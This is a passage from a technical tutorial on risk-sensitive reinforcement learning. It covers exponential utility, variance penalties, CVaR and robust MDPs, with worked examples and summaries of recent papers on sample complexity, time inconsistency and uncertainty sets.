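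Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, found both problems. They trained networks to predict exponential values for the task of balancing a pole on a cart, using two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings with θ between −1 and 1. The predictions and gradients were almost zero in the risk-averse settings, and orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary value network in the risk-seeking ones. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. They also tested a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 10. At θ = 10 the values exploded even though the agent stored them in a table instead of a network, and it could not reach its goal.

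Their remedy is an actor-critic method, which trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to predict their value (the critic). The critic outputs q(s, a), the logarithm of the exponential value, so the entropic score is −q/θ. The target for each recorded transition is

y = −θr + γq(s′, a′)

Training should reduce the squared difference between e^q and e^y, which requires changing q in proportion to

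e^q × (e^q − e^y) = e^m × f, where m = q + max(q, y)

The factor f always lies between −1 and 1, so only e^m can become extreme. For a risk-averse agent, the method controls it in three steps:

1. Calculate m for each transition in the current batch.
2. Subtract the smallest m in the batch from all of them. This changes the size of the whole update but not the balance between transitions.
3. Cap the result at 5 before taking the exponential, so that no transition counts more than e^5, or about 148, times as much as another through this factor.

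The cap keeps training stable, but when the values of m in a batch differ by more than 5, it also reduces the weight of the rare disasters that the objective is meant to emphasise. The method is also approximate because Granados and Pacheco prove their theorems for finite runs without discounting, while the program uses γ = 0.99 and a constant θ, as in Porteus's recursion.

With these changes, the agent learned to balance the pole under all four settings. Granados and Pacheco then tested the method on the swimmer, half-cheetah and ant in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robots earned rewards for speed in either direction, but on one side of the track the simulator added random noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 10 for the swimmer and half-cheetah and 7 for the ant. The noise averaged zero, so only a risk-averse agent had a reason to avoid it.

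Over ten random seeds per robot, the new method learned to spend little time in the noisy region and had average returns comparable to those of the other risk-averse methods. It did better on all three robots than an earlier exponential actor-critic from Noorani and colleagues, which shows the benefit of the numerical changes. Its final performance was about equal overall to that of a method that penalises the variability of single rewards, but better on the ant, the most complex of the three robots. The tests show that the agents can detect and avoid variability, but they are weaker evidence of how well the method trades return for safety, because a robot could avoid the noise simply by running the other way.

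Noorani and colleagues tested whether exponential utility also makes policies robust to a wrong model. They expected it might, because exponential utility is equivalent to a game against an adversary that is penalized for changing the probabilities. They trained policies to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. Policies trained with θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1 both learned faster than the risk-neutral policy and coped better with the changed lengths. Since one of these policies was risk-seeking, risk aversion cannot fully explain the improvement. Faster learning may account for part of it.

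Risk-seeking training can also help an agent discover rare rewards. Maddison and colleagues trained agents on a grid with a cliff, using an approximation to the entropic score. Agents with a strong enough preference for risk solved the task, while risk-neutral agents never did, even with 64 exploring in parallel. Thoppe and colleagues also list language-model alignment as an application of exponential utility, citing Jiang and colleagues (2025).

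### How much data it takes

Exponential utility can make learning much more expensive, because a failure may be too rare to observe and still dominate the score. Fei and colleagues measured the cost as regret, here in units of entropic score. For rewards between 0 and 1, runs of H steps and T steps of experience in total, they proved that any algorithm whose regret grows no faster than about √T must, in some environments, have a regret of at least the order of

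( (e^(θH/2) − 1) / θ ) × √(T ln T)

The entropic score always lies between 0 and H, as the return does, so the choice of units does not cause the exponential growth.

Their own algorithms had a much larger guarantee, with a factor of about e^(3θH²). For θ = 0.5 and ten steps that is e^150, compared with e^2.5 in the lower bound. Later work narrowed the gap. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, count the runs needed to find a policy whose score is within ε of the best. For small ε, and apart from constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs at most

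(S × A × H / ε²) × (e^u − 1)² / (θ² e^u), with u = θG

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and G is the largest return that any run can achieve. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. As θ goes to zero, the second factor becomes G², the risk-neutral value. Dividing by G² gives the extra cost of risk aversion:

| θ × largest return | Runs needed, as a multiple of the risk-neutral number |
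|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 220 |
| 20 | 1.2 million |

The environments that make learning this hard contain failures with a probability of about e^(−θH), which is one in 22,000 when θH = 10. Such a failure is just common enough to change the best policy, so the learner has to run the environment until it has seen several. Learning can be much easier in an environment without such failures. Using G instead of the length of the run also gives a lower estimate for tasks with few rewards, such as a long delivery with a single reward at the end.

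For discounted problems, Bahrami and colleagues proved a similar bound in October 2026. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, and an objective that reapplies the entropic risk measure at every step, as in Porteus's formulation. The number of samples grows as e^(θ/(1−γ)), while the best previous guarantee had twice that exponent. With γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.1, this reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to about 22,000. The known lower bound has the same exponent, so any further improvement in the worst case could come only from the other factors.

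### Choosing θ

The effect of θ depends on the scale of the returns, so each task needs its own value. Granados and Pacheco used θ = 1 to train a risk-averse policy for an inverted pendulum but chose from 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05 for the three larger robots. They list this tuning as one of the method's main limitations.

The size and frequency of the failure in question give a rough starting point. Suppose it lowers the return by L and has a probability p. If θL is well below 1, the score is close to the mean with a small penalty on variance. At

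θ ≈ ln(1/p) / L

the failure counts about as much as all the successful runs together. For route A, with L = 100 and p = 0.05, this is about 0.03. Far above it, the score depends almost entirely on the failure, and if losses have no upper limit the objective can even become infinite.

It also helps to train with several values of θ to see where the policy changes. In the safe-or-risk example, Porteus's version switches from risk to safe at a θ of about 0.0021. The example's value of 0.1 is nearly fifty times higher and produces the same policy, but with a far more extreme estimate of the risky action. The smaller value is better for learning because the amount of data needed grows so quickly with θ.

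A large θ also makes the score depend heavily on whether the simulator includes a failure at all. With θ = 0.1, raising the chance of reaching the bad state from zero to one in 10,000 lowers the score of a single risky choice from 1 to −9.5. Doubling the chance from 1% to 2% lowers the score less, from −47.6 to −53.8. A designer who sets a large θ should therefore spend more effort on finding missing kinds of failure than on refining the estimated rates of known ones.

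## Training with variance penalties and worst-outcome averages

The θ of exponential utility is hard to choose because it has no everyday meaning. Variance is more familiar, and Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, give this as a reason to penalise variance directly. The usual objective is to maximise

E[R] − k × Var(R)

where R is the return and k ≥ 0 sets the aversion to risk. For small k, it ranks policies almost as exponential utility with θ = 2k does. Other versions maximise the mean while keeping the variance below a limit, or maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation and a standard measure of an investment fund's performance.

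### The whole return or single rewards

Var(R) measures how much the total reward varies from run to run. In 2020, Bisi and colleagues proposed penalising the variance of individual rewards instead. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure as the spread of rewards around a single average taken over all steps and runs.

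The variance of the return can be very different from the per-step variance. Suppose a policy earns +1 or −1 at each of 100 steps. If one coin toss at the start determines all 100 rewards, the return is 100 or −100 and its variance is 10,000. If a new toss determines each reward, gains and losses largely cancel and the variance of the return is 100. The per-step variance is 1 in both cases.

For runs of a fixed length, the per-step variance still limits the variance of the return. Cacciamani and colleagues prove two inequalities which imply that, over 100 undiscounted steps, the variance of the return is at most 100² times the per-step variance. The single-toss case reaches this maximum. The limit no longer holds if the length of a run is random. Suppose a robot receives a reward of exactly 1 per step until it falls, which ends the run. Its return depends entirely on when it falls, but its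 per-step variance is zero, so a per-step penalty would do nothing to prevent the fall.

Per-step variance can also penalise rewards that involve no risk. A trader who sells a large holding usually expects bigger losses early, when each price drop affects more unsold shares. Bisi and colleagues' measure penalises this uneven pattern even if the trader knows it in advance. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore compare each reward with the average for its own time step.

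### Good luck counts as risk

Variance treats a return far above the mean as just as bad as one equally far below it. Take k = 0.1 and a fair gamble between 1 and 100. Its mean is 50.5 and its variance is 49.5², or about 2,450, so its score is

50.5 − 0.1 × 2,450.25 ≈ −194.5

A sure 0 scores 0 and wins, although the gamble always pays more. The same happens for any k above about 0.021.

Cacciamani and colleagues describe a correction that penalises the squared distance from a target only up to 1/(2k) above it. Gains beyond that point don't change the score. This is equivalent to letting the agent discard part of a gain before the variance is calculated. In the example, the agent would keep 11 of the 100, for a mean of 6, a variance of 25 and a score of 3.5, so the gamble beats the guaranteed 0.

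### Plans that the agent later abandons

A second defect appears when the agent makes decisions one after another. A coin pays 60 on heads. On tails, the agent can take a sure 10 or a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. With k = 0.05, the two plans have these scores before the toss:

- Take the sure 10 on tails: mean 35, variance 625, score 35 − 31.25 = 3.75.
- Gamble on tails: mean 36, variance 624, score 36 − 31.2 = 4.8.

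The agent should plan to gamble. But once the coin has come up tails, the sure 10 scores 10 and the gamble, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 96, scores 7.2, so the agent now prefers the sure 10. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

The total variance is the sum of a part due to the coin and a part due to the gamble. The gamble has a variance of 96 but happens in only half of the runs, so it adds 48. Gambling also raises the average payment on tails from 10 to 12, closer to the 60 on heads, which reduces the coin's part from 625 to 576. After the toss, only the gamble's variance is left.

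The objective can reward deliberate losses. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent that receives unexpectedly large early rewards may try to lose money later to keep the variance small. If the agent in the coin game could throw money away, its best plan would be to discard 30 of the 60 on heads and take the sure 10 on tails, which would give returns of 30 and 10 and a score of 15.

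A trained policy with fixed parameters will carry out the original plan, including the gamble. Time inconsistency is a problem when a program replans during the run, because the program will abandon plans that its earlier choices depended on. Time inconsistency also rules out the ordinary Bellman equation, which assumes that the best plan from the start is still best from every later state.

An alternative is to treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium policy, a plan that none of them has a reason to change. In the coin game, this means taking the sure 10, which lowers the score measured before the toss by 1.05 points. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, learn such policies in continuous time by alternately improving the policy for a modified reward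 and updating the predictions of future outcomes on which that reward depends. In a portfolio problem with a known solution, the learned policy was close to the true equilibrium after 10,000 episodes.

### Why the best policy is hard to compute

Even with a perfect model, finding the best trade-off between mean and variance can take an impractical amount of computation. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an MDP has a policy whose total reward has a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v. An algorithm that decided this quickly in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast general method.

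Their proof uses a simple MDP. With probability one half, the run ends immediately with zero reward. Otherwise it passes through n states, and in each state i the agent chooses whether to gain or lose a fixed amount r_i. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. For example, if the amounts are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the agent can gain 7 and 3 and lose the rest. Deciding whether such a split exists for a long list of large numbers is a standard NP-hard problem.

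The problem's difficulty also depends on the information the policy uses. If the policy uses only the time and the current state, the problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. If it also uses the reward collected so far and can randomise, workable methods exist for whole-number rewards of moderate size. With 10 states, 20 steps and rewards between −5 and 5, there are at most 10 × 201 = 2,010 combinations of state and accumulated reward. Measuring the same rewards in cents instead of dollars raises this maximum to about 200,000.

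A policy can also reduce the variance by remembering the accumulated reward. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at the second. A policy that remembers the first reward can always finish with a total of 1, while the variance is at least 0.25 without this memory. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) noted that there was still no efficient way to optimize the mean and variance of accumulated rewards over a finite run, although portfolio selection and inventory management need one.

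### Following the gradient

Most practical methods settle for a policy that small changes cannot improve. Tamar and colleagues derive the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. Let J be the mean return, V its variance, and G the sum over a run of ∇ ln π(a | s), the direction that makes the chosen actions more likely. Then

∇J = E[R × G]

∇V = E[R² × G] − 2J∇J

The last term is a product of two averages, and a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of it. The squared mean return is a simpler example. If the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the squared mean is 25, but squaring the return of one run gives 50 on average. Multiplying the returns of two independent runs gives 25 on average.

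A program can therefore use two independent runs per estimate. It can also keep running averages of the mean and variance, updating them with larger steps than the policy so they keep up with the slowly changing policy. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026), Tamar and colleagues established this two-timescale approach, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh later extended it to discounted returns and proved convergence.

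Training with a variance penalty can converge without reaching the best policy. In an example from Tamar and colleagues, the agent makes two choices, each worth +1 or −1. Always choosing +1 returns 2 and always choosing −1 returns −2, both with zero variance, while choosing at random adds variance. If the penalty weight k is 1 and the agent starts by choosing +1 less than a quarter of the time, the gradient drives it to choose −1 every time, which gives the lowest expected return. This happens because choosing +1 slightly more often would increase the variance penalty by more than it increased the expected return.

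### Gini deviation and per-step methods

Luo and colleagues (2023) replaced the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. It has the same units as the return. Variance is half the average squared difference, so it grows much faster when returns are far apart. With a weight of 1, the mean minus the Gini deviation is the average of the lower of two returns, so no gamble can score below its worst outcome. The gamble between 1 and 100 scores 25.75.

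The preferred plan can still change after the toss. In the coin game with a weight of 1, planning to gamble if the coin lands tails scores 22.8 before the toss, while planning to take the sure 10 scores 22.5. Once the coin has landed tails, the gamble scores 7.2 and the sure 10 scores 10, so taking the sure 10 becomes the better choice.

Per-step variance is easier to optimise because it can become part of the reward. Mean-variance policy iteration, which Zhang, Liu and Whiteson published in 2021, alternates between two steps:

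1. Fix a number y as the estimate of the average reward, and train the policy with any ordinary algorithm on the reward r − k(r − y)².
2. Set y to the new policy's average reward, and repeat.

If each step is exact, the objective never gets worse, because the average is the value of y that minimises the squared distance. This per-step method roughly matched exponential utility in Granados and Pacheco's robot tests. The tests also included the Gini method, but it used PPO while the others used a different learning algorithm, so the results don't isolate the effect of the risk measure.

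### A variance penalty without a second critic

Many methods for the variance of the whole return train a second critic to predict it, and errors in this critic can mislead the policy. In September 2026, Panda and colleagues proposed doing without one. Their table-based version of Q-learning trains each action value toward

r + γ × max over a′ of [ Q(s′, a′) − k × min( spread(s′, a′), cap ) ]

There are two alternative ways to estimate the spread. Random scaling measures how far each value has moved around its running average during training. Bootstrapping keeps ten extra tables, each trained on a random half of the transitions, and measures how much their values differ.

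They tested the method on a 12-by-12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal. A central zone gave random rewards that averaged zero, so only a risk-averse agent had a reason to walk around it. With random scaling and k = 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean stayed between roughly 35 and 40. An actor-critic version, tested on a continuous map, reduced the variance by 40–50%.

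The measured reductions are large, but the penalty is only a substitute for the variance of the return. Both estimates measure uncertainty in the learned mean. With enough data and shrinking learning steps, the ten tables would converge to the same values even if the returns remained highly random. The convergence proof requires the spread to be bounded but does not require it to be accurate, so the final policy may not maximize the mean minus k times the variance.

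Panda and colleagues also trained policies to control a heater in the production of superconducting wire. They used a simulator fitted to 970 minutes of factory data and added noise that grew near the heater's limits. The aim was a high critical current, the most that the wire can carry without resistance. These are the results for random scaling:

| k | Mean current (amperes) | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Mean of worst 10% of returns |
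|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

At k = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return fell by 63%, but the mean current also fell by 6%. Bootstrapping with the same k raised the standard deviation of the return from 4.48 to 5.55. Panda and colleagues explain that the noise in this task came from chance, whereas disagreement between the tables mainly reflects a lack of data.

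Returns at k = 1 have a higher mean than at k = 0.01, and a higher average over the worst 10% of runs, but they also vary more. Panda and colleagues therefore regard k = 1 as too strong a penalty. An operator who worries only about bad runs would still choose k = 1, although the worst-run averages differ by only 0.9 points.

### Conditional value at risk

The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, with α = 0.1. CVaR is the mean return over the worst share α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α goes to zero. An equivalent definition is

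CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − (1/α) × E[ max(z − R, 0) ] }

The best z is the value at risk, the return that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. The average inside the formula is the expected amount by which the return falls below z.

Route A from the delivery example has a return of 100 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR is 0 at α = 0.05, 50 at α = 0.1 and 75 at α = 0.2. Route B has a CVaR of 92 at every α because it never fails in the simulator, so route A is the best choice only if α is above 0.625. Unlike θ or k, α is a share of runs and does not depend on the units of the return. CVaR also avoids the first defect of variance, because the gamble between 1 and 100 scores at least 1 at every α and so always beats a sure 0.

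### Training on the worst runs

In 2015 Tamar, Glassner and Mannor proposed a gradient method for CVaR. In its basic form, training repeats four steps:

1. Complete a batch of runs with the current policy.
2. Sort them by return, and let z be the return at the edge of the worst share α.
3. Discard all the runs above z.
4. Adjust the policy in the direction of the average of (R − z) × G over the remaining runs. Because R − z is negative or zero, this makes the actions in the worst runs less likely.

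The method uses data inefficiently. At α = 0.05, it learns from only the worst 50 runs in a batch of 1,000 and uses the other 950 only to locate z. An update based on 1,000 bad runs therefore requires simulating 20,000.

Learning can also stop altogether. If a policy fails in 10% of runs and every failure returns 0, then at α = 0.05 the worst 5% of runs, which are the only ones used for the update, all return 0, and so z is 0. R − z is zero for each of them and the policy doesn't change, even if some of the discarded runs show how to avoid the failure. Starting with α near 1 and lowering it gradually helps, because the early updates also use the successful runs.

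The benefit can still justify the cost, as in Mannor's Tetris example, where the worst runs gained more than the mean lost.

### Planning for CVaR, and a flawed shortcut

CVaR is time-inconsistent too. In the coin game with α = 0.5, the worst half of the runs is the half with tails. Before the toss, planning to gamble after tails therefore has a CVaR of 12, while planning to take the sure 10 has a CVaR of 10. After tails comes up, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages only 4, so the sure 10 has the higher CVaR.

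This affects distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns and so uses every run. A program can compute each action's CVaR from that distribution. But if it applies α = 0.5 afresh in every state, it will take the sure 10, and the CVaR of the whole game will be 10 instead of 12.

One sound solution, used by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, is to fix z and track the reward collected so far. Minimising the expected shortfall below z is then an ordinary MDP problem with one extra state variable. In the coin game with z = 20, the sure 10 falls short by 10 and the gamble by 8 on average, so the agent chooses the gamble both before and after the toss. The program solves this problem for many values of z and keeps the best result. The drawback is that the accumulated reward can take a huge range of values.

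Chow and colleagues (2015) tried to avoid this by instead tracking the risk level α, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the coin game, the level starts at 0.5 and rises to 1 after tails, because every run with tails belongs to the worst half. At level 1 the agent compares plain means and correctly gambles. Chow and colleagues built a dynamic program on this idea, and many later papers adopted it.

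In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved that this program can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. If it chooses the certain 0, the worst half of the runs averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that receive −50 and another 30% that receive 10, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the program returns 4.

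The error comes from the order of two steps. Let w be the fraction of the worst half that comes from state 1. For a given w, the average is

gamble: max( 10 − 60w, 90w − 50 )

sure 0: 10 − 10w

The correct calculation first fixes the action and then finds the w that gives the lowest average. This is −14 for the gamble, at w = 0.4, and 0 for the sure 0, at w = 1. Chow and colleagues' program instead picks the better action for each w and then finds the lowest average, which is 4, at w = 0.6. Achieving this value would require the agent to change its action in response to w, which no single policy can do.

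The program does give the right CVaR for a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues suspect this is why the error went unnoticed. The error also affected applied work, including motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar program that maximises the value at risk is correct, because both steps are maximisations, so their order doesn't matter.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that for policies that depend on the risk level, the program's value is never below the true CVaR and may be above it. Anyone using such a policy should therefore measure its CVaR on complete simulated runs instead of relying on the program's value.

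Godbout and Durand also show that the program cannot produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting α, which was one of its main attractions. In their example, runs that start with α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters, so an operator who changes α has to train again.

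## Optimising for the worst model in a set: the robust MDP

Exponential utility, variance penalties and CVaR all measure risk within one transition kernel, so none of them helps if that kernel is wrong. Solving a robust MDP instead means finding the policy with the highest mean return under the worst kernel in an uncertainty set 𝒫. If the true kernel is in 𝒫, the policy's mean return is guaranteed to be at least this worst-case value. The shape of 𝒫 mostly determines how hard the problem is to solve.

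### Rectangular sets

A kernel has one row for each state and action, which lists the probabilities of the next states. In an sa-rectangular set, nature can choose every row independently. In an s-rectangular set, the rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but not on the rows of other states. In symbols, 𝒫 is a product of smaller sets:

sa-rectangular: 𝒫 = product over all (s, a) of 𝒫_sa

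s-rectangular: 𝒫 = product over all s of 𝒫_s

Grand-Clément tests for s-rectangularity by building a third kernel from any two in the set, copying the rows of some states from one and the rows of the remaining states from the other. The set is s-rectangular if the third kernel always belongs to it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the types of rectangularity with a model that has three unknown probabilities. In state 0, action a leads to state 1 with probability x, and action b does so with probability y. In state 2, the only action leads back to state 0 with probability z. If each unknown can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is sa-rectangular. If y must equal 2x, with x between 0.1 and 0.4, the set is only s-rectangular. If z must also equal x, the probabilities in state 0 determine those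 in state 2, and the set is not rectangular at all.

### The robust Bellman equation

Fix a policy π and suppose that its worst-case values v(s′) from the next step onward are known. In state s, nature wants the rows that make the immediate reward plus the discounted future value as low as possible. If the set is s-rectangular, this choice does not restrict nature's choices in other states, so a single kernel can be the worst in every state at once. The policy's worst-case value therefore satisfies

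v(s) = min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σ over a of π(a | s) × Σ over s′ of P_s(s′ | a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

Nature's problem here is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted rows. To find the best policy, we put a maximum over the action probabilities π(· | s) in front of the minimum, which gives the robust Bellman equation.

It becomes simpler if the set is sa-rectangular. Each action then has its own worst case, and the best choice is the action whose worst case is highest:

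v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫_sa of Σ over s′ of p(s′) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

Value iteration works as before, and each pass still reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size. By a bound in Grand-Clément's notes, if the first pass changes no value by more than 1, the values are within 0.01 of the solution after at most 70 passes for γ = 0.9 and 922 for γ = 0.99. The policy chosen from these values can be worse than the best one by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error in the values. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, that is almost 2, so guaranteeing a good policy takes more passes than getting accurate values.

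### One backup, and ten steps

A single application of the right-hand side to one state is called a backup. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states, worth 10 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Leaving out the reward and the discount, the ordinary backup gives

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

If nature may move up to 0.1 of the probability, it moves it from the good state to the bad one:

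0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

When there are more than two next states, the program sorts them by value and moves probability from the best to the worst until it has used up the budget. If the best state reaches zero probability first, the program continues with the second best.

A loss of one point in nine at each step compounds into a much larger loss over many steps. A robot that survives each step with probability 0.9 survives ten steps with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 0.8 per step, the probability of surviving ten steps is about 11%.

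The budget for each action matters as much as overall caution. In the walking example, the robot should walk slowly if nature can raise the fall rate of fast steps from 10% to 20% but slow steps stay safe. Suppose the designer instead lets nature add 10 percentage points to the fall rate of every action, even though slow steps are well understood and fast steps are not. Slow walking is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.81), or 5.26, against 7.14 for fast walking, so the robust policy is to walk fast.

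### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The robot at the fork, which comes from Grand-Clément's notes, needs a randomised policy. Suppose that on every visit the first branch leads to the prize with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If the policy picks the first branch with probability x, it reaches the prize with probability

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)

Nature can choose any p from 0 to 1. The expression is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1 and equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. A policy that always picks the same action has x = 0 or x = 1, so in the worst case it never finds the prize. The best choice is x = 1/2, the coin toss from before, which finds the prize half the time whatever p is.

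Remembering the first visit helped the robot earlier because p could only be 0 or 1. If p can also take any value in between, nature can pick p = 1/2, and the robot then learns nothing useful from the first visit. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if an s-rectangular set is closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its kernels), some policy that uses only the current state is optimal from every starting point, though it may have to randomise. For sa-rectangular sets, convexity is unnecessary and a fixed action in each state is enough.

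The choice between the two kinds of set therefore depends on whether errors in different actions are linked. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions each lead to a reward of 50 or 100. A single unknown probability, between 0.1 and 0.9, is the chance of getting 100 from one action and 50 from the other. If nature can choose this probability after seeing the action, it can reduce the mean reward to 55. If nature must choose it before the agent acts, a policy that picks an action by tossing a coin guarantees a mean of 75. The second assumption is usually right for estimation errors, because they exist before the agent acts.

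### Faster algorithms for s-rectangular sets

An s-rectangular set can also limit the total error across the actions in a state. Suppose two actions both have a nominal value of 9, as in the backup above, and nature may move a total of 0.1 of probability between them. Always taking the same action guarantees only 8, because nature can apply the full 0.1 to that action. Choosing each action with equal probability guarantees 8.5.

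The calculation is harder than in the sa-rectangular case because the program has to find the best mixture and the worst rows together. For years, the usual method was to give this problem to a general-purpose solver, once per state on each pass. Ho and colleagues split it into a smaller problem for each action, which is to find the least change to the action's row that lowers its value to some level u. In the example, this means moving (9 − u)/10 of probability for each action. The two amounts add up to the budget of 0.1 at u = 8.5, which is the answer. With more actions and next states, the program searches for the u at which the changes add up to the budget.

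Ho and colleagues' method covers limits on the sum of absolute errors, the sum of squared errors, and KL divergence and similar measures. They report that it is several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. The method requires a limit that is a sum of separate terms for each action, which excludes some sets that statisticians would find natural, such as ellipsoids with correlated errors.

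### When one unknown affects many states

Many real unknowns, such as the wind along a route or the wear on a motor, affect more than one state. A set that includes these links between states is generally not rectangular, and finding the worst kernel in it can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy.

Grand-Clément proves this with a reduction that he adapts from Goh and colleagues. Imagine n towns joined by one-way roads, and a traveller who starts at home and earns 1 on every day spent there. Nature chooses the probabilities of taking each road, under the condition that the probabilities of entering each town also add up to 1. This condition links the rows of different states. It also implies that the traveller returns home after at most n days on average. Nature wants to delay the return, and the lowest conceivable mean return is

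1 / (1 − γ^n)

Nature can achieve it only if the traveller always takes exactly n days, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1.54 if such a trip exists and higher if it does not. A fast method for evaluating the worst case would therefore also solve the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a road map has such a trip.

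The robust Bellman equation does not avoid this problem. Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed convex set, the equation is correct for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular.

The usual workaround is to replace the true set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee remains valid but may be far too low. Suppose a drone receives a reward of 1 for each leg of a round trip that it finishes on time. Depending on the wind, it is on time with probability p on the way out and 1 − p on the way back, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Its expected total reward is 1 for every p. The rectangular set also includes a headwind on both legs, which gives a worst case of 0.

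Independent errors cause a similar problem. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compare a ball, which limits the combined size of all the errors, with the box that encloses it. The corners of the box are models in which every estimate is badly wrong at once. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

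Suppose the robot's ten steps pass through ten different states, each with an estimated survival rate of 0.9. If the ball limits the sum of squared errors to 0.1², nature's worst choice is to lower each rate by about 0.03, and the robot survives with probability 24%. The enclosing box lets nature lower all ten rates by 0.1, which gives the 11% from before. The ball describes the errors better if they are independent. If one slippery floor causes all of them, every estimate may be 0.1 too high, and the ball would exclude the true model.

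### What non-rectangular methods can do

Kumar and colleagues argue that sets defined by a single ball may escape the hardness result, because the general proof needs a set with many separate linear constraints. This removes a known obstacle, but it does not prove that a fast algorithm exists. Their method starts from the fact that a ball is the union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the error budget among states and actions. For a fixed policy, the worst-case return is

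J − γ × max over b and k of (k · v)(d · b) / (1 + γ k · v_b)

Here J and v are the policy's mean return and values under the nominal kernel, and d measures how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. The vector b gives the error budget that nature allocates to each state, and k gives the direction, the same in every state, in which nature moves probability among the next states. The denominator corrects for the change in visits caused by changing the kernel, and v_b is the discounted total of b from each state onward. Nature therefore lowers the return most by allocating its budget to the states the policy visits most and moving probability from high-value states to low-value ones.

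In experiments, algorithms based on this formula did much better than brute-force search. However, the derivation assumes the ball is small enough that no kernel in it contains a negative probability. A model with impossible transitions cannot meet this condition, because any reduction of a zero probability makes it negative. Most physical systems have such transitions. For example, a robot cannot cross a room in one step. The formula also only evaluates a given policy, so finding a better one requires a separate method.

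Factor models are another kind of non-rectangular set that is manageable under extra conditions. In a factor model, every row of the transition matrix is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions. Grand-Clément shows that solving such a model is as easy as the sa-rectangular case if the reward does not depend on the next state. If the reward does depend on it, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with one unknown distribution.

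The second kind, called "lightning does not strike twice", allows nature to depart from the nominal kernel at most k times in a run. With k = 2, the robot's chance of surviving ten steps is 0.9^8 × 0.8^2, or about 28%. The program adds the number of departures so far to the state, then solves a larger, ordinary rectangular problem. This assumes that the controller can tell when a departure happens, but it can rarely tell from a single fall whether the odds had changed.

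### Sizing the set from data

If the set contains the true kernel, the policy's true mean return cannot be below its worst-case mean return over the set. Grand-Clément points out that if the procedure that builds the set captures the true kernel with probability 95%, this lower bound holds with probability at least 95%. The designer therefore needs a confidence region for the transition probabilities.

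For an action with two possible next states, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. After n independent trials, the chance that the observed frequency is more than ε from the true probability is at most

2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

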